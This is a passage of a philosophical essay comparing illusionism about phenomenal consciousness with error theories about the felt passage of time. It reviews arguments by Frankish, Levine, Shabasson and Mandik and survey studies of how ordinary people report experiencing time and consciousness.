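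The comparison with colour may even favour weak illusionism. Chalmers thinks an experience can be accurate by our ordinary standards without being perfectly accurate. An ordinary apple isn't perfectly red, but it has a physical property that normally causes red-looking experiences, so we usually count our experience of it as accurate. Likewise, if some brain state normally causes us to represent a reddish feel in introspection, perhaps we represent that state accurately enough when we call it reddish. Illusionists would have to explain why we should judge introspection by a stricter standard than colour vision.

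Frankish could answer that people are more willing to accept that redness is a way of reflecting light than that pain is just a pattern of brain activity.

### Levine's doubt

Joseph Levine doubts that we could have such rich and specific ideas of felt qualities if those qualities didn't exist. The idea of a ghost is vague, and believers can disagree about what ghosts look like. But someone remembering the look of a ripe tomato seems to have one particular quality in mind, and she could easily distinguish it from the look of an orange.

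According to Frankish, Levine holds that when we think about what an experience is like, the felt quality is itself part of the thought. This is like sending a decorator a paint sample instead of a description. Chalmers and others have made similar proposals. If they are right, we can represent a felt quality in this way only if it exists.

Frankish replies that a representation doesn't represent something just because it contains it. Putting iron filings into a representation wouldn't make it represent iron. Rey argues that some mechanism would also have to detect the features of the quality and represent them to the rest of the mind. But this second representation wouldn't contain the quality, so we would need another account of how it represents the quality. Illusionists could then use that account without assuming that the quality exists.

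This seems right. The paint sample works only because the decorator can look at it, and nobody is inside the head to look at the felt quality. But realists would still have an advantage. They could say that the mechanism represents felt qualities because it responds to them. On the illusionist's view, the mechanism responds only to physical properties, and it is unclear why it doesn't just represent those.

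Frankish accepts that illusionism fits badly with theories on which a representation gets its content from its causal connections to the thing represented. An illusionist could reply that our concepts of felt qualities are made up of simpler concepts that do refer to something, or that felt qualities would cause us to use these concepts if such qualities existed. Frankish finds neither option attractive and suggests two others.

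### Two accounts from Frankish

According to *functional-role* theories of content, what a concept represents depends on what it does in a person's thinking. On this view, a child can have a concept of a dragon even though there are no dragons, because the concept is connected to her ideas of wings, fire and danger, and affects what she draws and fears. Frankish suggests that our concepts of felt qualities get their content similarly, from their connections to other concepts, sensory and introspective representations, associations and behaviour.

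If a concept's role determines what it represents, the concept doesn't need to co-vary with something that doesn't exist. But it is hard to say which role would make a concept represent a felt quality instead of a physical property that the person knows little about. Someone might find a state easy to recognise, hard to describe and very unpleasant without believing that it has any special quality. The illusionist has to say what else the role must include, and she can't appeal to the feel itself because she denies that it exists.

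Frankish's other, more specific suggestion is that our concepts of felt qualities may be *hybrids*. One part is a general theory that experiences have simple, intrinsic properties that we know about directly. The other is an ability to recognise particular sensory states. Someone looking at a tomato recognises her visual state and thinks of it as having "*this* kind of phenomenal property". She recognises something real, but it isn't a property of the kind she has in mind. In the same way, a gullible person at a séance might point at some cheesecloth and talk about "that kind of ectoplasm".

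This is a good answer to Levine's doubt about richness. The general theory can be vague, because the ability to recognise sensory states supplies the detail. If a person's visual system can distinguish thousands of shades, she can think of thousands of felt qualities as "this kind" and "that kind", even though she has no words for most of them.

The hybrid account also shows how one could represent a felt quality by combining modest contents. We have plenty of opportunities to learn what it is for something to be simple or to belong to an object in itself. But a realist will say that an ingredient is missing. Suppose Balog's yogis came to believe that the brain states they can pick out, which don't feel like anything, had simple, intrinsic properties. It is far from obvious that they would then believe the states had *feels*. If Frankish added an emotional component, he would have to explain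 why that was enough.

The origin of the general theory also matters. Frankish suggests that it could be innate, worked out by each person, or picked up from culture. If the theory is innate and affects what introspection represents, illusionism can still be about a persistent misrepresentation, but if people just learn and believe it, the hybrid account describes a cognitive error.

### Shabasson's way out

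Shabasson avoids much of the problem by denying that introspection represents felt qualities at all. On his theory, people unconsciously infer that felt qualities exist because they assume something must justify their judgements about their experiences. He thinks when we look at something red and contemplate the reddish feel, "we are contemplating nothing whatsoever", although we are convinced otherwise.

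We represent felt qualities *conceptually*, in that we have beliefs about them, but none of these beliefs captures what it would be like to have a reddish experience.

He then has to explain how we can tell two nonexistent qualities apart when we don't represent what either is like. He answers that we associate them with different things. We connect the reddish quality with tomatoes and strawberries, and the greenish one with grass and unripe bananas. We also connect each with a different sensory state, and we can tell those states apart. When we imagine the reddish quality, we may produce a faint copy of the state we are in when we see something red. When we judge that the reddish quality is closer to the orange one than to the green one, our judgement is really about how similar the sensory states are.

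Shabasson would answer Levine by denying that our ideas of felt qualities are rich. He points out that we can explain how a unicorn differs from a leprechaun, although neither exists, because we represent both. But we can't explain to someone blind from birth how the reddish quality differs from the greenish one. He concludes that these qualities seem impossible to describe because we have no detailed representation of them but are convinced that we do.

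This explanation is ingenious, but the comparison with unicorns doesn't prove it. People can often represent something in detail without being able to describe it, such as a friend's face or the sound of a clarinet. Shabasson thinks anything we represent must be describable at least in principle, which a realist is unlikely to accept. His explanation also requires us to be completely wrong in thinking we have a particular quality in mind when we look at a tomato. Frankish's hybrid account requires a smaller error, since on that account we are at least attending to a particular sensory state.

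Shabasson, however, can accept the whole argument modelled on Miller's. Introspection can detect which kind of sensory state a person is in and represent nothing more. The false content appears only when the person draws a conclusion from this, which is almost exactly where a cognitive error theorist would locate the mistake.

### Is it easier to believe than to perceive?

Cognitive error theorists still face part of the problem, because people who falsely believe that their experience represents robust passage must be able to represent robust passage in thought. But this is much less puzzling than representing it in perception, since we can combine concepts almost however we like, including concepts that don't come from the senses. Philosophers who deny that time robustly passes must understand what they are denying, so people can clearly think about robust passage whether or not it exists.

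A passage illusionist might suggest that thoughts affect what experience represents, a possibility that Braddon-Mitchell considers. Miller argues only that our capacities for detecting features of time wouldn't produce experiences of time passing, and she says she knows of nobody who thinks these experiences arise in some other way. A belief in passage could produce them, but passage illusionists who said so would have to explain why the experience persists in people who have given up the belief. They also could no longer say that people first came to believe in passage because they experienced it.

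Moving the problem to belief helps a cognitive error theory of consciousness less than it helps one about the passage of time. Robust passage would be a change as to which events are objectively present, but it is much harder to say what a felt quality would be without using words such as "feel" or "what it is like", as Mandik complains. An error theorist about consciousness therefore still has to explain what people believe when they believe that their experiences have felt qualities. She can use Frankish's hybrid concepts or Shabasson's account, but she then faces the objections to them.

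For time, the more difficult question is why people would form the belief. People can easily represent a flying horse, but hardly anyone believes in one. Miller's point about complexity makes the question harder for inferentialists and misdescriptionists. If objective presentness is too sophisticated for Annie to represent, we might wonder how many people have ever thought about it. Someone who says that time flies may never have considered whether some events are present in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's point of view. If she has no belief about this, she isn't under an illusion of robust passage, but she isn't making the cognitive error either.

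## What people report, and the view that only theorists are mistaken

Passage illusionists and cognitive error theorists disagree about why people say they experience time passing, but both assume that people do say so. Illusionists about consciousness likewise assume that people in general have the illusion that illusionists describe.

For a long time, philosophers based these assumptions mostly on their own testimony. The dynamist George Schlesinger wrote that hardly any experience seems "more persistently, or immediately given to us" than the flow of time. But in *Skeptical Notes on a Physics of Passage* (2015), a theorist reports finding no awareness of passage at all through careful introspection. Neither report shows what someone who has never read about the subject would say.

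### Does time seem to move?

*An Empirical Investigation of Purported Passage Phenomenology* (Latham, Miller and Norton, 2020) reports two online experiments, with 321 and 327 US residents, on whether people feel time passing. People rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Six statements described time as moving, such as "It feels like time is whizzing towards me", and four described the person as moving through time. Each statement also appeared in a negative form, such as "I cannot feel time passing".

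Latham and colleagues expected nearly everyone to agree strongly with statements about time moving, because dynamists and passage illusionists usually trace the experience of passage to basic perceptual mechanisms, which shouldn't vary much from person to person. But on a scale where 4 is neutral, the average rating for these statements was only 4.74 in the first experiment and 4.99 in the second. For the negative versions, reverse-scored so that a high number still favoured passage, the averages were 4.34 and 4.06.

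Miller later used one statement to show how much people differ. In the first experiment, about 40 per cent strongly agreed that the future feels as if it is ahead of them and moving towards them, about 11 per cent strongly disagreed, and about half did neither. However, most of that last group were not undecided. The full results for this statement come out as follows:

| Answer | Share of people |
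|---|---|
| Strongly agree (6 or 7) | 39.6% |
| Weakly agree (5) | 27.4% |
| Neutral (4) | 10.3% |
| Weakly disagree (3) | 12.1% |
| Strongly disagree (1 or 2) | 10.6% |

So two thirds of people agreed at least weakly. Allowing for the effect of wording, Latham and colleagues estimate that between half and three quarters of people agree with statements of this kind.

They suggest that the answers were lukewarm because the experience itself, or what it indicates about the world, is ambiguous. People who agreed that time seems to move usually also agreed that they seem to move through time, and agreed with the second idea a little more strongly. Perhaps everyone has a single experience that neither description fits well, so the wording of the question can easily sway their answers.

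A less interesting explanation is that many people answered carelessly or misread the negative statements. In the second experiment, 81 per cent of people agreed with "I can feel time passing" and 39 per cent agreed with "I cannot feel time passing", so at least a fifth agreed with both. Their answers to the positive statements about time moving also did not correlate with their answers to the negative ones. Latham and colleagues recognise that some people tend to agree with whatever they read, but think ambiguity is also part of the explanation.

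It is also hard to say how weak an average of 4.74 is without a comparison. Latham and colleagues didn't ask about a feature of experience that nobody disputes, such as whether one sound seems to come after another. The rating for passage would look much weaker if people had given that statement a 6 than if they had given it a 5.

### Feeling and seeing time pass

Shardlow, Lee and colleagues used plainer statements in *Exploring people's beliefs about the experience of time* (2020) and got much firmer answers. They asked 429 adults, about half online and half at public events, to rate from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that they feel time passing and that they see time passing. 83 per cent agreed that they feel it and 78 per cent that they see it. The most common answer to both statements was 100. More than 80 per cent of people gave consistent answers to the positive and negative versions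 of the statements.

Someone who says she feels time passing may only mean that one thing happens after another, which non-dynamists accept. Shardlow and colleagues therefore asked people to rank four accounts of what it means for time to pass. The most popular, which 54 per cent put first, was that things move from the future to the present to the past. Another 23 per cent chose "What time is 'now' changes". Under the other two accounts, time passing means only that different things happen at different times.

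Shardlow and colleagues counted the first two accounts as dynamist. They found that 261 of the 358 people they could classify (73 per cent) both claimed to experience time passing and understood its passing in a dynamist way. Only 24 people said they neither felt nor saw it pass.

The 73 per cent figure is probably too high, because a non-dynamist can agree that what time is "now" changes. Latham and colleagues describe the harmless sense of "time passes" in almost these terms. Even the most popular account could be a figurative way of saying that tomorrow's events will later be yesterday's.

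More than half of the participants said they chose their account because they experience things that way, and this was about equally true whichever account they chose, whether it described anodyne or robust passage.

Shardlow and colleagues conclude that most people take themselves to experience time passing. They suspect that the metaphors in the earlier survey discouraged people from agreeing, since someone may hesitate to agree completely that time is "a moving river". Miller thinks that the two sets of data look similar and together suggest that people do not strongly report experiencing robust passage.

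Miller is right that the results are more alike than they first appear. Shardlow and colleagues say the neutral answer was the most common for nearly all of the earlier statements, but Latham and colleagues' tables show only about one person in ten choosing it. Her conclusion is harder to accept given how many people in the second survey agreed completely. Most people will say they feel time passing, but fewer will say it is whizzing towards them. Neither survey included a direct question about whether experience presents one time as objectively present, so neither shows that most people believe it does.

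This may also explain why most of Braddon-Mitchell's students agreed with him that experience does not represent robust passage. He was presumably asking about something more specific than whether they feel time passing.

Both surveys were in English, so they can't show whether speakers of other languages would answer similarly. Researchers have compared languages by telling people that Wednesday's meeting has moved "forward" two days and asking which day it is now on. People who think of time as coming towards them should say Monday, and people who think of themselves as moving through time should say Friday. English speakers are divided, German and Mandarin speakers tend to say Monday, and Swedish speakers tend to say Friday. But their answers only show how they interpret a sentence, and they could interpret it either way without having any particular experience of time.

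### Do the people who report passage believe in it?

Inferentialists think people believe they experience time passing because they already believe it passes. If they are right, people who believe in robust passage should be more likely to report experiencing it.

Latham and colleagues tested this by describing two universes and asking which was more like ours. In one, all events are equally real and none is specially present. In the other, things come into existence as time goes on. In the first experiment, the latter was a universe in which only the present exists, and in the second it was a growing block.

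People who chose the second kind of universe were no more likely to say that time seems to move. In the first experiment, they agreed slightly less with the statements about movement than the others (4.59 against 4.94), and in the second there was no significant difference. As Latham and colleagues acknowledge, this counts against the idea that belief in dynamical time leads people to misreport their experience. It is also a problem for dynamists and passage illusionists who think that people come to believe in robust passage by experiencing it.

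The result would be stronger if the descriptions had been easier to follow. About a third of people in the first experiment and half in the second failed to answer two of the three questions checking whether they understood their chosen universe. Excluding them did not change the main results, but even those who passed may not have had settled views about such an abstract subject.

A later study, *Agentive Explanations of Temporal Passage Experiences and Beliefs*, used different descriptions and again found no connection between believing in robust passage and reporting an experience of it. People's sense of control over their actions did predict their reports. Those who agreed with statements such as "I am in full control of what I do" were considerably more likely to agree that time, or they themselves, seemed to move (correlations of 0.56 and 0.60). This fits Nick Young's proposal that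 we mistake the feeling of our own activity for the passage of time.

But the researchers recruited 820 people and had to exclude so many that they compared only 100. They also found a weaker positive correlation between reports of passage and *negative* agency, which they measured with statements such as "Nothing I do is actually voluntary". If a sense of agency makes time seem to pass, we would expect a negative correlation. Some participants may simply have been agreeing with most of what they read.

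An inferentialist could reply that she means only the everyday belief that time passes, not a theory about which events are real. Latham and colleagues did not test the everyday belief. The problem with this reply is that if people start from a belief in anodyne passage, they should conclude that their experience represents anodyne passage, and most non-dynamists would say that they are right.

### Is anyone but philosophers wrong?

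Miller describes a third position as another natural option for people who deny that experience represents robust passage. On this view, our experience of time is accurate and people in general don't misdescribe it. Only some philosophers are mistaken, because they wrongly believe that people describe their experience as presenting robust passage. Miller says that the survey by Latham and colleagues suggests this might be so, and that Natalja Deng and Matt Farr may hold views of roughly this kind.

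If Deng is right that we experience only anodyne passage, someone who says "I feel time passing" can be making a true statement about an accurate experience. An error theorist has to show that the speaker means more than anodyne passage.

*The Three-Times Problem* (Farr 2023) distinguishes the time of physics, the time we experience, and "folk time", which is how people ordinarily think and talk about time. In Farr's view, philosophers too quickly assume that whatever belongs to folk time also belongs to experience, and then ask neuroscientists to explain an illusion that may not exist. He has also argued that when people describe time as flowing like a river, they aren't expressing a belief that could be true or false. If they have no such belief, an error theorist has no false belief to explain.

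Farr illustrates the difference between experiencing change and experiencing time with a patient who could not see motion. When she poured coffee, the stream looked to her "frozen, like a glacier". Farr argues that coffee can look frozen by appearing not to move as time goes on, but time itself can't appear to stand still in that way. If he is right, seeing coffee flow normally isn't an experience of time flowing either.

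Farr's suggestion about metaphor is more plausible for "time flies" than for the answers people gave to Shardlow and colleagues. People who chose one account of passage over three others, and said they did so because of their experience, seem to have been stating a belief. Farr allows that some of folk time may come from false beliefs about experience, so his position doesn't rule out cognitive error altogether.

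On the third position, ordinary people may still be wrong about time itself. In an earlier survey by Latham, Miller and Norton, *Is Our Naïve Theory of Time Dynamical?*, about 70 per cent of US residents held a view of time closer to a dynamical theory than to a non-dynamical one. If time does not robustly pass, most of the residents surveyed were wrong. Miller points out that people can believe that time robustly passes without their experience representing it that way, but someone who says that only philosophers are mistaken still has to explain where the belief comes from.

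Ordinary beliefs about time are also less uniform than philosophers often suppose. Lee, Shardlow and colleagues (2022), in *Toward an Account of Intuitive Time*, asked adults about short statements such as "Time has a direction" and found three incompatible patterns of answers. The most common pattern did not closely match everything philosophers attribute to common sense. Since the three patterns can't all be right, at least some of these people must be wrong about time, whatever their experience is like.

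The most plausible version of the third position is therefore quite limited. Many people who say that they feel time passing may be describing their experience correctly, and philosophers may have read a theory into their words. But some of the people who think that events move from the future into the past probably also think that they can feel this happening. Cognitive error theory may be true of them, even if it is not true of everyone.

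### Do other people find consciousness puzzling?

Chalmers's *meta-problem* of consciousness is to explain why people think consciousness is so hard to explain. (It differs from Kammerer's illusion meta-problem, which is to explain why illusionism seems absurd.) Both realists and illusionists can work on the meta-problem, but it is partly an empirical question who thinks consciousness is hard to explain. The survey Kammerer cites can't settle that question, because most of the respondents were academic philosophers or graduate students.

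In 2010 the philosophers Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery published a study of whether non-philosophers think of experience as philosophers do. Participants read about a simple robot that picked out a red box, or that received an electric shock. Philosophers tended to deny both that the robot saw red and that it felt pain. Non-philosophers also tended to deny that it felt pain, but were much more willing to say that it saw red. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people don't group seeing red and feeling pain together as states with felt qualities.

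One objection is that "see red" can simply mean "detect red things", which a machine can do. People may have used the words in that sense for the robot while still thinking that their own experience of red has a felt quality. The results are good evidence that ordinary speakers can use "see" without implying felt qualities, but they leave open whether people's own experiences seem to have such qualities when they introspect.

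Iris Berent has tested how people react to the thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. When Mary first sees red, she seems to learn something new, and some philosophers conclude that her experience involves something non-physical.

Berent (2023), in *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology*, traces this puzzle to two biases. People tend to think that each person has an essence, which lies in the body. They are also intuitive dualists, so the mind seems to them separate from the body, and knowledge seems especially immaterial. Seeing a colour involves the eyes, so it seems to happen in Mary's body and to change who she is. Learning facts about colour seems less bodily, so it seems to change her less.

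Her later commentary, *Consciousness isn’t “hard”—it’s human psychology that makes it so!*, reports that people regarded Mary's experience of colour as physical, and that the more physical it seemed to them, the more significant they thought it was. So they shared philosophers' sense that something important happens to Mary, but not the conclusion that it is non-physical. They also seem to have reversed the common view among philosophers that knowledge is easier to explain in physical terms than experience is.

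Berent thinks her results fit illusionism and challenge Chalmers, because they suggest that psychological biases produce our intuitions about consciousness. She accepts that her results can't test the strong illusionist's claim that consciousness itself is an illusion. The results are also awkward for illusionists in one respect, because Frankish originally argued for illusionism from the way felt qualities seem to resist physical explanation, and the people in these experiments apparently didn't think Mary's experience resisted it at all.

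Frankish could answer that they may have called it "physical" only because it happens in the body. Someone can be certain that a toothache is in her tooth and still think that no description of nerves could capture how it hurts. To find out whether people think this, researchers would have to ask more directly, for example whether two people with exactly alike brains might still see red differently. Someone who answered yes would be treating the look of red as something more than what the brain does.

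### Was there ever an illusion to explain?

Mandik's *qualia quietism* comes closest to the third position in the debate about consciousness. He holds that talk of phenomenal properties has too little content to be worth affirming or denying, and he suspects that only people who have studied philosophy would say their experiences have such properties. On this view, a woman who says a tomato looks red is right about the tomato and about how it looks to her, and she has no further belief to correct.

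The third position about time says that some philosophers have a false belief, whereas Mandik thinks that philosophers' claims about phenomenal properties aren't definite enough to be false. So a survey can't settle the matter by asking people whether their experiences are "phenomenal". Researchers can test only his second claim, about who would describe their experiences in this way, and they would have to avoid the word "phenomenal", as in the question about two similar brains.

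Frankish sometimes comes close to Mandik's view. In *Phenomenal Consciousness*, he separates everyday talk about what experiences are like from philosophers' notions such as qualia, and says we need to give up only the philosophers' notions. Sytsma and Machery's results fit this well. But if everyday talk needs no correction, it is unclear why we should think ordinary people are under an illusion.

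Frankish replies that everyday talk about experience tracks how things affect us, but introspection misrepresents these reactions as simple qualities. He therefore expects people to find it very natural to talk about qualities, just as a good psychological explanation of belief in ghosts would lead us to expect people to talk about ghosts.

Illusionists also reply to Mandik that the intuition is widespread and hard to dislodge. The surveys give little support to the first claim, since they suggest that people outside philosophy don't sort mental states as philosophers do and don't find colour experience especially non-physical. Neither Sytsma and Machery nor Berent tested the second claim, which would require changing people's minds about felt qualities and then asking whether the impression remained. An intuition could also be rare in surveys but easy to produce in anyone who attends to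 her experience for long enough, though Mandik would say that such a person has started doing philosophy.

Tom Clark, a realist, argues that the idea of a felt quality is an ordinary one. He cites a dictionary that defines a quality as what makes an elementary sensation "fundamentally unlike any other sensation". He thinks people can describe their experiences this way without committing themselves to any theory of what felt qualities are. Dictionary definitions don't show how many people think about their sensations like this. But if Clark is right that the idea is ordinary and neutral, Mandik is wrong that only philosophers believe in felt qualities. Frankish would also lose his reason for saying that everyone else is mistaken, unless introspection adds something that the ordinary idea leaves out.

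### What an answer leaves open

Suppose two women both give a 6 to the survey item "I can feel time passing", but for different reasons. The first woman's experience represents time as robustly passing, and she reports it correctly, so passage illusionism is true of her. The second woman's experience represents only one event after another, but she believes that it represents robust passage, so cognitive error theory is true of her.

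Better questions can rule out some other explanations of the answer. Asking what "passing" means should identify people who are thinking only of anodyne passage, and including negative statements helps identify people who agree with everything. But the two women would also give the same answers to these questions. Shardlow and colleagues accept that their data show only what people *claim* to experience, and that some people may experience time passing without believing that they do.

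*Agentive Explanations of Temporal Passage Experiences and Beliefs* proposes an experiment that could make some progress. Researchers would give people ways to describe their experience without the language of movement, then ask again whether time seems to pass. Fewer people should now report passage if they had only lacked suitable words, but the new words should make no difference if they really believed that they were experiencing passage.

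But passage illusionists would also expect the new words to make no difference, since they think the original reports were correct. The experiment could therefore show that some people had merely chosen the wrong words, but it couldn't distinguish a false belief about experience from an illusion. A similar experiment on consciousness would have the same limit. A woman might learn to describe her experience of a tomato entirely in terms of its effects on her and still insist that it had a reddish feel. A realist would say she was right, an illusionist would blame introspection, and a cognitive error theorist would say she still had a false belief.
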